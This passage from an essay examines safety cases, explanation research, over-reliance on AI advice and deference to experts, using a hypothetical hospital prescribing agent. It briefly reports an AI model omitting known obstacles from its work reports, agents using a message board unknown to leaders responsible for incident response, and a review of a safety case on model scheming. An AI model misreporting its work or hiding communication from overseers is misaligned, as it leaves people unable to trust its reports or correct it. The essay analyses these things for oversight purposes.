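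Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has a more basic objection. He thinks that writing safety cases harms people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. Feakins and colleagues answer that a proper safety case is a way of gathering evidence about risk throughout a system's life, and that Greenblatt is really objecting to "paper safety", in which people write a case only to confirm a decision. Their account of what safety cases should be is fair, but Greenblatt is worried about what people will actually write when a release date is approaching. The Nimrod's safety case became paper safety even though regulations required a safety case and an independent adviser was paid to check it.

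### System cards and hazard logs

Feakins and colleagues see system cards as a partial equivalent of a hazard log, the running list in which safety engineers record each hazard and what is being done about it. The researchers do not measure how complete the cards are or how customers use them, but the comparison is still useful because it shows what a customer would have to add.

Each entry in a hazard log has a status, and engineers can link it to an action that somebody must carry out. If a risk remains after all reasonable measures, a named risk owner decides whether to accept it or spend more on reducing it. A developer can publish a finding in a system card without a status, a linked action or a risk owner. For example, OpenAI frankly disclosed that GPT-6.2 Astra was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting its work, but a director could read this, agree that it sounds bad,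 and take no action.

The director could instead turn the card into a log. The entry for this finding might read, "The agent may fail to open a kidney result and not mention it. Owner: head of pharmacy. Status: open until we have tested the agent on thirty records with the result missing." Most of the card's findings would need only a line explaining why they do not matter for discharge prescriptions. Writing those lines would take an afternoon, and the director would learn much more about which findings matter than by reading the card twice.

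### When AI writes the safety case

People could produce impressive paperwork without understanding it long before language models existed. Haddon-Cave found that some consultants had their secretaries prepare safety cases, and that they padded reports to give them what he called a "thud factor" and to justify invoices. Padding used to cost money, but a supplier can now have a language model draft a consistent 200-page safety case overnight and revise it within hours whenever the director objects.

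In a 2025 report for NASA, Graydon and Lehman reviewed proposals to use language models to produce or assess assurance arguments. According to Bloomfield, they criticised the lack of a rationale for doing so. He answers part of the criticism by describing what he expects from his own tool, which uses formal logic to assemble safety cases from reusable "theories". Each theory is a general argument with the conditions under which it holds. One for the hospital might be that a program that blocks every dose above a maximum prevents overdoses, provided the maximum is right for the patient and nobody can bypass the program. Bloomfield hopes the tool will cut errors and needless variation between cases and speed up the work, so that reviewers can concentrate on whether the theories are sound.

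He then lists five ways in which this could go wrong:

- A language model may produce an argument that is plausible but incorrect, with errors that reviewers find hard to detect.
- A field may have no reusable theories yet, in which case the tool saves no effort.
- Checking a theory may take as much understanding as checking the whole case would have done.
- Reviewers may discuss and challenge less when they are handed a finished argument.
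- The argument may hold together but lose its connection with what happens in the real setting.

Bloomfield and his colleagues compiled this list by brainstorming, so it shows what to look for but not how often each problem occurs. A shortage of theories differs from the other problems because it wastes the supplier's time but does not mislead the director. Losing the connection with the real setting is probably the greatest danger at the hospital. Suppose the generated case includes the sentence "All signing doctors complete training before using the agent." The sentence fits the text around it, and most safety cases would contain something similar. But agency doctors cover many of the hospital's night shifts, and nobody has trained them. A human author might also have made this mistake, but one who spent a night on the wards might have discovered it.

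The effect on review meetings is harder to see. Colleagues who receive a polished draft tend to correct its wording, whereas if they build the argument together, someone may mention that the weekend drug list comes from a different system, and the whole group learns this. Bloomfield suggests "designed friction", meaning deliberate pauses and prompts that make reviewers question the reasoning. For example, the hospital could ask each reviewer to write down the three failures they most expect before opening the supplier's case, and then look for those failures in it.

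He also borrows the term "epistemic debt" for what happens when people build things with AI faster than they come to understand them, and so cannot repair them later. The evidence comes from novice programmers and may not apply to experienced safety engineers.

Software can also help people check a safety case. A simple program could have counted the Nimrod's open hazards, and Bloomfield expects automatic checks for unused evidence to be worthwhile. If the supplier's tool detects that the trial data came from an older version of the model, the director learns something important. Using the same tool to write the explanation of why the older data are good enough is much riskier.

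### The dispute over nuclear licensing

The nuclear industry, which introduced safety cases, is now arguing about how much of this work it needs. In his *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* for the UK government, John Fingleton calls for regulatory reform so that the country can deliver nuclear projects. Sofia Guerra and Heidy Khlaaf take the opposite side in *Fission for Algorithms*, published by the AI Now Institute, and describe how nuclear regulation is being undermined to serve AI. Bloomfield cites Fingleton when he warns that safety cases may have lost sight of their purpose, and Guerra and Khlaaf when he describes the growing pressure to work faster.

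His position is consistent. Engineers lose nothing, and may understand their plant better, when they no longer have to write the same description in nine documents, but they do lose something if they no longer have to work out why a temperature limit is where it is. From outside, both changes look like a shorter licensing process. The Office for Nuclear Regulation requires that the responsible people own their safety case and can use it, which suggests a way to tell the two changes apart. After a reform, or after an AI system has drafted the limits, somebody can ask the plant's staff what would happen if they exceeded a limit. If they can answer, the change has probably removed only paperwork.

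### Why people should still write things down

Haddon-Cave could reconstruct what happened with Nimrod only because people had kept the documents, though the case is usually cited as an argument against documents. The records showed which hazards were open in 2004 and who had signed. If the three organisations had settled everything in conversation, nobody could have proved that H73 had been listed.

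Documents also preserve what people would otherwise forget or never hear. XV230 flew for nearly 37 years, far longer than most people stay in one job. Hospitals have the same problem over shorter periods, because their junior doctors move on every few months. If a shared hazard log had contained one open entry about the agents' message board, OpenAI's leaders might also have learned of the board before testing resumed in July 2026.

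A written argument is also easier to challenge. The pharmacist can't easily dispute a general feeling in the hospital that the agent is fine, but she can point to the sentence about training and say that it is false. Feakins and colleagues value the trail a safety case leaves for auditors for similar reasons. That trail is of little use if auditors never look beyond it. A former railway inspector told the inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash that auditors tended to "chase paper trails" instead of checking what was happening on the ground.

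### How to recognise a document that someone understands

Haddon-Cave wanted safety cases to be succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and light on documents. But the full argument for a complex system may run to hundreds of pages, so the Military Aviation Authority separates the safety case, which is the whole argument and its evidence, from the safety case report, which is a concise account of it at one point in time. The director can reasonably insist on reading the report in full.

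Several features suggest that the people behind such a report understood what they were writing about:

- Ward doctors and pharmacists helped to write it, and can point to something they changed.
- The few hazards that could kill someone take up most of the space, and misspelt ward names do not appear beside them as if they mattered equally.
- Every open hazard is marked as open, with the name of the person dealing with it.
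- Between each claim and its evidence there is a reason that a reader could dispute.
- The latest changes are more recent than the latest model update.

A supplier who knew this list could imitate most of it, and a language model could do so in minutes. The director should therefore choose a serious hazard, find the person named beside it, and ask what they have done about it since the model last changed. Anyone who had done this with Hazard H73 in 2004 would have found that nobody had properly assessed it.

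## Whether explanations help people understand and rely wisely

The person named beside a hazard may sincerely believe they understand it, and so may the medical director who listens to them. A supplier can respond to almost any doubt with more explanation, such as a reason under each draft or an afternoon with an engineer. In tests by psychologists and computer scientists, explanations often made people more confident and more willing to agree with the system, whether or not they could tell when it was wrong.

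### The illusion of explanatory depth

In 2002, the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people how well they understood ordinary things. Gaviria and Corredor (2024), in *Understanding, fast and shallow*, describe the procedure. Participants:

1. learned to use a 7-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding;
2. rated how well they understood the workings of 48 items, such as a zip and a can opener;
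3. wrote a step-by-step explanation of four of them;
4. answered a question that depended on knowing the mechanism, and then read an expert's explanation;
5. rated their understanding again.

People rated their understanding of an item lower after trying to explain it than before. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. Later researchers used data from two of the original studies to estimate the effect at about half a standard deviation, which psychologists usually call medium.

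People overestimated their knowledge of mechanisms more than their knowledge of capital cities, film plots or how to cook pasta, so a general tendency for hard tasks to make people more modest can't be the whole explanation. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing how its parts produce what it does. For example, someone pairing a phone with a speaker who asks "How does this work?" wants to know which button to press. A director who has watched the agent draft thirty prescriptions may know exactly how to use it and mistake this for knowing where its errors come from.

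Experts are subject to the illusion too. Gaviria and Corredor cite a study in which graduates overestimated how well they could explain topics from their own field, but not everyday topics such as how WiFi works. The supplier's engineer may therefore be most overconfident about the part of the agent that the director most needs explained. AI may strengthen the illusion, because people tend to feel they know whatever they can easily look up. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* predicts that the illusion will grow as answers become easier to get, but does not measure this.

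The illusion of understanding seems fairly easy to expose. Meyers et al. (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, found that explaining one unrelated phenomenon is enough. Perhaps a director who had just failed to explain how the hospital's lift works would be humbler about their understanding of the agent. But people who lowered their ratings of their own understanding after failing to explain a zip still didn't know how a zip works.

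### The same illusion with explanations of AI

*I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) reports two studies that looked for the illusion in people who had received explanations of an AI system: a supervised study with 40 participants and an online study with 107 paid workers. The participants had no technical training and used a spreadsheet-like display based on SHAP, a method that, like LIME, shows how much each input contributed to one particular output. They built a picture of the whole model from these explanations of single cases, and their sense of understanding fell when the researchers examined it.

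*Explanation Navigator* (2026) reviews other studies with similar results. Users assume that an explanation of one case applies to all cases, and they infer too much from displays that highlight the influential parts of an input. They can make these mistakes even when the explanations are accurate.

People are also poor at noticing what an explanation leaves out. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023) compared several types of explanation. Participants found an explanation easiest when they understood the information it gave but had little grasp of what it left out. A chart showing that the dose depends mostly on kidney function is easy to read but does not show which kidney result the agent used. A fuller explanation, describing the model's architecture, did not help either. Participants found it hard to understand and still complained that it lacked detail.

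*Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), a survey of this research, cites a study in which people new to AI gained less from explanations than experts did but were more likely to feel satisfied without good reason. If the same is true at the hospital, the director's satisfaction with the supplier's explanations is weak evidence that the explanations helped.

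### How to measure reliance

Many researchers now measure what people do with a system's advice instead of asking how they feel about it. Over-reliance means following wrong advice, and under-reliance means ignoring correct advice. Appropriate reliance means following the system when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. To measure it, researchers need a task with known answers and a system that is sometimes wrong.

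Suppose a ward doctor reviews 100 test drafts, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong. The doctor then reviews another 100 with the same mix, but with the agent's reason under each dose.

| | Without reasons | With reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Right drafts accepted, out of 80 | 60 | 72 |
| Wrong drafts rejected, out of 20 | 12 | 8 |
| Appropriate decisions, out of 100 | 72 | 80 |
| Wrong drafts signed | 8 | 12 |

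The supplier could truthfully report that the reasons raised appropriate reliance from 72% to 80%, even though the doctor now signs twelve wrong drafts instead of eight. The reasons made the doctor more likely to agree, and because most drafts are right, agreeing more often raises the score.

A single score for appropriate decisions becomes more misleading as the agent improves. In the supplier's trial, a doctor who signed every draft unread would have made the appropriate decision 98.8% of the time. A careful doctor who caught all six errors but needlessly rejected ten good drafts would have scored 98.0%. The director should therefore ask for separate figures on how many good drafts the doctors accept and how many wrong drafts they reject, and give more weight to the second.

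### Explanations that raise agreement

In a 2021 study by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, people judged product reviews or answered law-school admission questions with help from an AI system about as accurate as they were. This help improved their results, but adding explanations did not improve them further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the system's advice, whether it was right or wrong.

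A more recent experiment, *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), produced a milder version of this result. It tested advice from a system that uses more than one type of data, with and without explanations in ordinary language. Explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points when the system combined its advice into one recommendation, and by 3.8 points when it gave separate advice for each type of data. But people overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The gain came from cases in which the system was right, and the paper warns against concluding that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

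Explanations may not even help people learn what a system can't do. *The Illusion of Competence* (2024) tested this with a system that answers questions about pictures. The system sometimes received greyscale versions of the pictures, so it had no information about colour. Explanations did not help participants notice this limitation, and they made the system seem more competent regardless of how well it performed.

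Showing people how a simple model works may not help them rely on it wisely. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh et al., 2021) reports experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. Some could see how the model calculated each price, while others saw only the result. People who saw a simple model's workings could predict its output better, but they were no better at following it when it was worth following. They were also worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to attend to.

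This suggests that showing the program's workings to a ward doctor with fourteen prescriptions to sign could distract the doctor from the patient's unusual weight. The case for letting a readable program calculate doses still holds, because the pharmacist would check the program in advance, with time to think and no patient waiting.

### Doctors and consultants

Most of these participants were members of the public doing unfamiliar tasks for small payments. Professionals might do better. In a trial published in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to diagnose patients with acute breathing failure from written cases and chest X-rays. On their own, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. Advice from a sound AI model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points if the model also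 marked the parts of the X-ray behind its advice.

The researchers also gave the clinicians models that were deliberately biased, for example towards diagnosing pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. These models lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. With explanations that could have exposed the bias, accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, which was not a statistically significant improvement. The harm from biased advice was much larger than the small gain from good advice, and the explanations did not clearly reduce it.

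*Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts* (Sankaranarayanan, 2026) describes a field experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues on the use of language models by 758 management consultants. The consultants could not tell in advance whether a task was within the AI's abilities. On tasks that were, AI improved the quality of their work by 32% and their speed by 25%. On a task beyond its abilities, consultants with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to reach a correct answer.

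### Whether people and AI do better together

A hospital that has a doctor check the agent's drafts assumes that the two together will do better than either alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) tested this assumption by combining the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together. The paper expressed the 370 resulting comparisons in a common unit, Hedges' g, roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation.

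On average, people and AI together did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). When people were better alone, the combination outperformed both (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better alone, the combination did worse than the AI (g = −0.54).

One earlier experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues discuss shows both patterns with the same design and equally accurate AI.

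| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. They have not tested this directly, but it fits the figures. It would be a reason for the hospital to have a pharmacist check the drafts for patients with failing kidneys, because she is probably better than the agent at those doses and a tired junior doctor may not be.

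On average across many experiments, neither explanations nor showing people how confident the AI was made a significant difference to the combined performance. *Engaging with AI* reports an experiment in which a stated level of confidence did improve how well people calibrated their reliance, although written explanations had no significant effect. That one positive result does not outweigh the average over so many experiments. But those experiments differ in much besides their explanations, and the average could show no change even if explanations helped in some experiments and did harm in others.

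The headline result also matters less to the hospital because it won't let the agent prescribe on its own. The more relevant comparison is with doctors alone, and on that comparison AI usually helped. The direction of the result also varied by task. Combinations of people and AI did worse when people chose from a fixed set of options, and significantly better when people created something, such as a text or an image. Signing or rejecting a finished draft is closer to choosing.

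Vaccaro and colleagues recommend giving the AI only the parts of a task that it clearly does better. Buijsman similarly proposes that AI support a doctor's reasoning instead of replacing it. The evidence for dividing the work this way is still thin. Only three of the experiments tried it, and their average gain could have been due to chance. All the experiments also predate today's frontier models, which will outperform the person checking them on more tasks. If the pattern holds, having a person check the AI at work will more often make the results worse, as with the hotel reviews, than better, as with the birds.

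### What people can do once the AI is gone

Sankaranarayanan ran an experiment to measure epistemic debt, the gap between what people can build with AI and what they can repair without it. He recruited 78 novice programmers, mostly students, and gave them up to 90 minutes to build a web application for choosing courses. A third worked without AI. Another third could use Claude 3.5 Sonnet freely. The rest could use the same model but had to explain each substantial piece of AI-written code before adding it to their program.

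A second AI model, from a different company, marked these explanations on a five-point scale. To pass, participants had to explain why the code worked, including how one part affected another. Participants who only described what the code did received a few guiding questions and had to try again.

Sankaranarayanan then switched off the AI for everyone and inserted a fault into each program. The programs no longer waited for the database to confirm an enrolment, so a course appeared on the screen but vanished when the user refreshed the page. Participants had 30 minutes to fix the fault.

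| Group (26 people each) | Average score of the program | Average minutes spent building it | People who repaired the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 65.2% | 88 | 18 |
| AI used freely | 92.4% | 48 | 6 |
| AI with compulsory explanations | 89.1% | 65 | 16 |

The people who had used AI freely built the best programs in the least time, but only six of them could repair what they had built. Many looked for the fault in the on-screen buttons because they had never had to think about how the program exchanged data with the database. Requiring explanations raised the repair rate almost to that of people who had worked without AI and barely reduced program quality.

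Sankaranarayanan defines epistemic debt as the program's score minus the rate of successful repair, which gives 69.3 points for free use and 27.6 for compulsory explanation. These figures are best ignored, since the formula subtracts a percentage of people from an average percentage of features that worked. The repair counts are much better evidence, but they come from one task in one sitting with beginners. People who had to explain their code also spent longer thinking about it, and Sankaranarayanan acknowledges that the extra time itself may have contributed to their success.

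The six people who repaired their programs after using AI freely had asked it an average of 4.2 questions about its code, such as why it had used a particular function. The other twenty had asked an average of 0.4. The questions may have helped, or more capable people may ask more of them. In a study by Shen and Tamkin that Sankaranarayanan cites, developers who learned a new programming library with AI scored 17% lower on a later test than those who learned it without AI, and were not significantly faster. Those who asked the AI only for explanations did well on the test.

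A director who lets the supplier's software write the hospital's safety case is much like the novices who used AI freely. The document may be better than what the hospital's staff would have written in the same time. But when a ward changes how it records kidney results, staff will have trouble working out which claims are no longer true.

### Making people think before they accept

Reading an explanation passively may do little, but designers can make people think before they accept advice. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested this with 199 people who were choosing lower-carbohydrate ingredients for meals with AI advice. Some participants had to make their own choice before seeing the advice, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. Together, these designs, which the researchers call cognitive forcing, reduced over-reliance more than simple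 explanations did, but did not eliminate it.

People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. The benefit also went mainly to people who enjoy effortful thinking, who may need it least. Similarly, 72% of Sankaranarayanan's participants who had to explain their code initially found the requirement annoying or an obstacle, yet 64% of those who later repaired the fault said having to explain the code was the only reason they had known where to look. If a hospital drops a check because doctors dislike it, it may lose an effective safeguard against over-reliance.

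The extra time is easier to calculate. If each doctor had to write down the dose they expected before seeing the agent's draft, and this took one minute, 200 discharges would take an extra three hours and twenty minutes a week. If the agent saves ten minutes on each discharge, the hospital would keep nine-tenths of the saving. Compulsory explanation takes longer, at about 14 minutes in total for the typical programmer, and people needed an average of 2.4 attempts to pass each check.

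People can also learn to satisfy such a check without thinking. In 62% of the rejected attempts, participants had just repeated the request they had typed or the names in the code. They did this within their first hour and a half, while being observed. A ward doctor who has seen the same prompt hundreds of times will probably have found a sentence that gets past it. Neither experiment ran long enough to show whether the benefit lasts once the check becomes routine, so the hospital would have to keep measuring it, perhaps by adding a few deliberately wrong drafts to a training system each month.

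### When explanations help

Explanations have helped people reject wrong advice in some experiments. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2023) reports five studies in which 731 people tried to solve mazes with help from a simulated AI. The researchers varied how hard the maze was, how hard the explanation was to check, and how much money a correct answer earned, and all three affected over-reliance. In a difficult maze, an explanation reduced over-reliance if checking it took much less effort than solving the maze. The researchers conclude that people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain, and often sensibly decide not to check.

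Many of the disappointing results arise because the explanation doesn't help people check the AI's answer. An explanation of why a hotel review looks fake gives the reader nothing to check it against, whereas a reader can check a line drawn through a maze by seeing whether it crosses a wall.

The content of an explanation also matters. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) cites an experiment in which causal explanations helped people recognise when an AI system was wrong, and notes that people are more likely to question a decision when a visual explanation and a written one conflict. *From Text to Trust* (2025) cites another experiment, in which people relied less on wrong advice when the system highlighted only the parts of its explanation that matched their own reasons for a decision. This may work because people already have their own reasons and notice when the system highlights nothing that matches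 them.

The timing of explanations can also affect how well people rely on a system. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) reports experiments in which members of the public answered science questions and doctors made diagnoses with advice from an AI system. The system gave reasons for its advice when a person's trust was low and reasons against it when trust was high, which reduced inappropriate reliance by up to 38%. Forced pauses when trust was high also reduced over-reliance.

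In the successful cases, people usually had something outside the explanation to compare it with, and could make the comparison with little effort. The hospital can arrange this without explaining anything about the neural network, by having the agent show which test result it used. "5 mg, based on the kidney result of 3 March" lets a doctor who knows that the patient arrived that day and has got worse since see at once that the result may be out of date, whereas "5 mg is appropriate for this patient's kidney function" gives the doctor nothing to check. The agent could also show the latest result beside the one it used.

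### From signing a draft to approving the agent

Nearly all these experiments resemble the ward doctor's job more than the director's. Participants judged one output at a time, usually within an hour or two, and the researchers knew the right answers. The director makes one decision about thousands of future drafts, discusses it with colleagues over several weeks, and may not learn for months whether it was right. So even if an explanation doesn't help a doctor catch a wrong dose, the experiments can't rule out that it might help the director decide which patients to exclude. Developers similarly learned what was wrong with their wolf detector from the snow in the background.

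They also do not show that senior people are immune to the illusion of explanatory depth. *It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees* (Körner, Schütz and Petersen, 2024) tested whether power strengthens the illusion, in three studies with 607 people. Power made people more overconfident in general but had only a small effect on the illusion. In the first study, most participants were students, and those in the powerful group only imagined choosing a flatmate, so it is weak evidence about someone who has run a hospital for ten years.

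Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024), in *Information That Matters*, came closer to the director's situation. They asked 24 people, recruited from a job agency and an apartment complex that housed mainly retirees, to decide whether an institution should adopt an AI system. One system predicted people's chances of finding work, and the other was a wristband that monitored older people's health. During two 15-minute periods, participants could ask a researcher anything, and the researcher explained the answers aloud.

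Participants became more confident in their decisions, but many had trouble finding the information they needed and judging how well they had understood it. Those who already saw high risks asked why anyone wanted to deploy the system, while those who saw low risks asked how it worked. A director who already likes the agent may therefore ask the supplier's engineer how it reads a record but never ask why the hospital is buying it.

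The interviews involved a small number of people who would not have to answer for the outcome, so they cannot show how often executives make the same mistakes. However, some participants tried to leave what they didn't understand to somebody else, a difficulty that hospital board members will recognize.

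## Relying on what other people understand

A board member who leaves the hard part to someone else may be acting sensibly. The medical director cannot personally check how the developer trained the model, how the supplier's results tool handles dates, which drugs need a lower dose when kidneys fail, and whether night doctors read what they sign. Each of these could occupy a specialist's whole career. The director must rely on other people for most of them, and needs good grounds for choosing whom to rely on and for what.

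### Good reasons to trust someone else's reasons

In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) lists things he believes without having the evidence, such as that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car stalls because of its carburettor. He could look into any one of them but not all. He argues that a person has good reasons to believe a claim if they have good reasons to think that someone else has good reasons to believe it, even if they could not do the research themselves or follow the expert's evidence. Otherwise, people would become less rational as their society learned more, because each would hold a smaller share of the evidence.

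The director's reasons for trusting the pharmacist about a dose concern the pharmacist and add nothing to the evidence about the drug. Hardwig concludes that a chain of people who rely on one another must end with someone who has the evidence. If one person guesses that the agent reads the latest kidney result and nine others repeat it, the claim has no more support than the original guess.

He also holds that a layperson cannot rationally refuse to defer to someone they accept as an expert. The layperson may raise objections but must let the expert judge their merit. He allows exceptions where the expert has a stake in the answer, is lying, or is covering for colleagues. Such suspicions matter less between experts, who can test an argument regardless of who makes it.

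The exception applies to most of what the supplier tells the hospital, since the supplier has a stake in almost every answer it gives. Hardwig also limits his argument to claims for which there can be evidence. The supplier's engineer may be an expert on the results tool, but that expertise does not extend to how many wrong doses the hospital should accept in return for shorter waits.

### Judging experts without being one

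Hardwig describes a layperson's trust in experts as blind. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) thinks this goes too far, because someone who cannot assess an expert's reasons may still have grounds for thinking one expert's reasons are better than another's. He discusses five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, credentials and ratings, interests and biases, and track records.

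Suppose the engineer says that the corrected agent always uses the latest kidney result, but the pharmacist thinks it still misses results from an outside laboratory, which arrive as scanned letters. The director can ask them to debate it. Even if the director can't judge each point, they may notice that one person answers every objection while the other leaves several unanswered. Goldman accepts this as a sign of greater expertise, but warns that speed and polish are poor signs because a well-coached witness has both. The engineer may be quick and polished from having answered the same questions at thirty hospitals.

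Agreement from other experts is worth less than it seems if they all got their opinion from the same place. Goldman shows this with probabilities. Let H be the claim that the agent always uses the latest result, and suppose the director starts with no view either way. The engineer would assert H 90% of the time if it were true and 45% of the time if it were false. The engineer's word therefore doubles the odds, from 1:1 to 2:1, and the director should now be 67% confident. If a consultant then agrees, the director should multiply the odds by

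P(consultant agrees | engineer asserts H, and H is true) / P(consultant agrees | engineer asserts H, and H is false)

A consultant who only read the engineer's report might agree 80% of the time whether H is true or false, so the ratio is 1 and the director should still be 67% confident, even after ten such consultants agree. A consultant who ran the agent on a fresh set of records might agree 95% of the time if H were true and 10% if it were false. That consultant's agreement multiplies the odds by 9.5, to 19:1, or 95% confidence. A consultant can also add evidence by starting from the engineer's reasoning and looking for faults in it.

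In *When experts disagree*, David Coady accepts that counting experts is often a bad idea but denies that Goldman's principle about dependent experts holds in general. It seems possible to learn something from a follower. If a pharmacist known for exposing bad software has chosen to trust this engineer, her choice is some evidence about the engineer even if she never tested the agent. But the director would need to know that she chose carefully. Three hospitals that copied the supplier's report into their own files would not provide this kind of evidence.

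Credentials are a form of agreement, since they show that established experts found someone competent. They cover only the field in which that person trained, so a doctorate in machine learning is little evidence that someone understands blood thinners.

A source's interests are often easier to discover than its competence. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. Some of that gap may have arisen innocently, for instance because companies mostly paid for studies of their more promising drugs. Even so, the supplier's favourable trial should count for less than the same result from the hospital's own pharmacy. The director can give more weight to a company's admissions against its own interest, such as OpenAI's disclosure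 about the obstacles that GPT-6.2 Astra left out of its reports.

Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of all. Laypeople can sometimes check them, because a claim that only experts can judge today may become one that anybody can judge later. If astronomers predict an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, few people can check the calculation now, but everyone in Santa Fe that day will be able to see whether the prediction was right.

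The director can use this within a week. Before the hospital runs the agent on thirty invented records, ten of which contain a scanned laboratory letter, the engineer and the pharmacist each write down how many doses it will get wrong and in which records. The director then only has to compare their predictions with the results. Either of them could predict one round correctly by luck, but after four or five rounds the director would know whose predictions to rely on, and about what.

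*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* is more pessimistic and proposes giving up on the problem as Goldman framed it. It accepts that laypeople do badly when they try to settle an expert dispute themselves, but doubts that judging the experts instead will reliably lead them to a better-justified view. This seems a fair worry about a juror, who hears two witnesses in an afternoon and cannot run a test. The director is better placed, because the hospital can make the experts commit to claims that it can then check.

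### Whether a group can understand what no member does

Hardwig's main example is a physics paper with 99 authors. Making the equipment took about 50 person-years, collecting the data took perhaps another 50, and one group spent about 60 more analysing a third of the data. Many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number. Hardwig thinks we have to accept either that a person can know something without having the evidence for it, or that the community knows it although no single member does.

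This is harder to say about understanding. *Group Understanding* considers two accounts. On the first, a group understands something only if most or all of its members do, so the hospital, the supplier and the developer would not jointly understand the agent, however well each specialist understood one part. On the second, a group's understanding does not depend solely on whether its members understand. Both accounts run into problems, including "distributed grasping", where each person understands a different piece and it is unclear who sees how the pieces bear on one another.

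Sven Delarivière defends treating some groups as subjects that understand. Such a group's abilities may be systematic without corresponding in any simple way to what its members do. Ludwig sees no need for an extra subject. He argues in *Is Distributed Cognition Group Level Cognition?* that when people solve a problem together, the only agents are the individuals who bring about the result, even if none of them could have solved it alone.

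OpenAI's experience in July 2026 suggests that a decision-maker doesn't need to settle this question. Some of its staff knew about the agents' message board, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not, so whatever the company understood as a group could not inform their decisions. A director who says "between us, we understand the agent" should be able to name the person who has combined what each of them knows.

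### What makes deference warranted

Barrett and colleagues distinguish direct grasp of part of a safety case from warranted deference. A decision-maker has direct grasp of a part if they can reconstruct and defend it themselves. If they cannot, their deference is warranted when they understand the part's role in the case and have defensible grounds to trust the people who understand the part itself. Barrett and colleagues require the decision-maker to identify and justify each instance of deference. Hills may be right that testimony cannot pass on understanding, but someone can defer to the pharmacist without gaining her understanding.

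If a program blocks any dose above a safe maximum, the director needs to know that it depends on the pharmacist's table of maximums, and who checked that table. A director who trusts the table but doesn't realize the program depends on it won't react when the supplier replaces it while the pharmacist is on leave. Without asking who checked the table, the director can only hope that it is right.

| Claim | If it is false | Whom the director can rely on |
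|---|---|---|
| The maximum doses are right | The program lets overdoses through | The head of pharmacy, who checked them and gains nothing from the sale |
| The results tool puts the newest result first | Any dose that depends on the kidneys may be wrong | The supplier's engineer, once a hospital programmer has tested the tool independently |
| Doctors catch most wrong doses | Most of the safety argument fails | Nobody, until the hospital measures it |
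| The agent will never invent a missing result | Doctors treat patients on false information | Nobody, because nobody understands the model well enough to promise this |

The last two rows need different responses. The hospital can find out how many errors doctors catch, and the director can then rely on whoever measured it. But the director can't rely on others for an understanding of the model that nobody has, so the hospital should remove the agent's permission to write results in the record. Barrett and colleagues met a similar limit in their own trial. They concluded that deference could not settle doubts about an unprecedented safeguard they had proposed, because there was no established practice to defer to.

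### Where warrant leaks away

In a large company, people defer to one another in chains. A chief executive may defer to a technology chief, who defers to a head of research, who defers to the safety engineers. Hardwig's condition is a good first test of such a chain, because some chains never reach anyone who understands the matter. The organisations that signed off the Nimrod's safety case could each point to another's approval, but nobody had properly assessed the hazard that most probably destroyed the aircraft.

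Even a chain that ends with a competent engineer can fail, because people shorten what they pass on. Suppose the engineer reports six wrong doses in 500 drafts, all among the eight patients whose kidneys had worsened enough to require a different dose. The head of research reports an error rate of about 1%, mostly in a small subgroup. The technology chief tells the chief executive that the agent is nearly 99% accurate. Nobody has said anything false, but the chief executive never learns which patients to exclude. If three people each pass on 90% of the doubts they hear, about 73% reach the person at the top. If each passes on 80%, about 51% do.

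These losses probably affect awkward findings more than reassuring ones, because everyone in the chain reports to somebody who would prefer to hear that the product is ready. The chief executive may also trust the technology chief for the wrong reasons. A record of building successful products is good evidence that someone can build products, but much weaker evidence that they can tell a careful safety engineer from a careless one.

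A chief executive can fix some of this without learning any engineering. The simplest step is to send the final one-page summary back to the engineer at the other end of the chain and ask what is missing. It also helps to ask each person in the chain separately which finding worries them most. If the engineer says "patients with worsening kidneys" and the technology chief says "nothing serious", the chief executive knows the concern was lost somewhere between them. Both steps work only if the engineer can answer frankly without damaging their career.

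### Relying on the developer

In 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming. An outside team examined it in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026). As the reviewers describe it, the argument has two steps:

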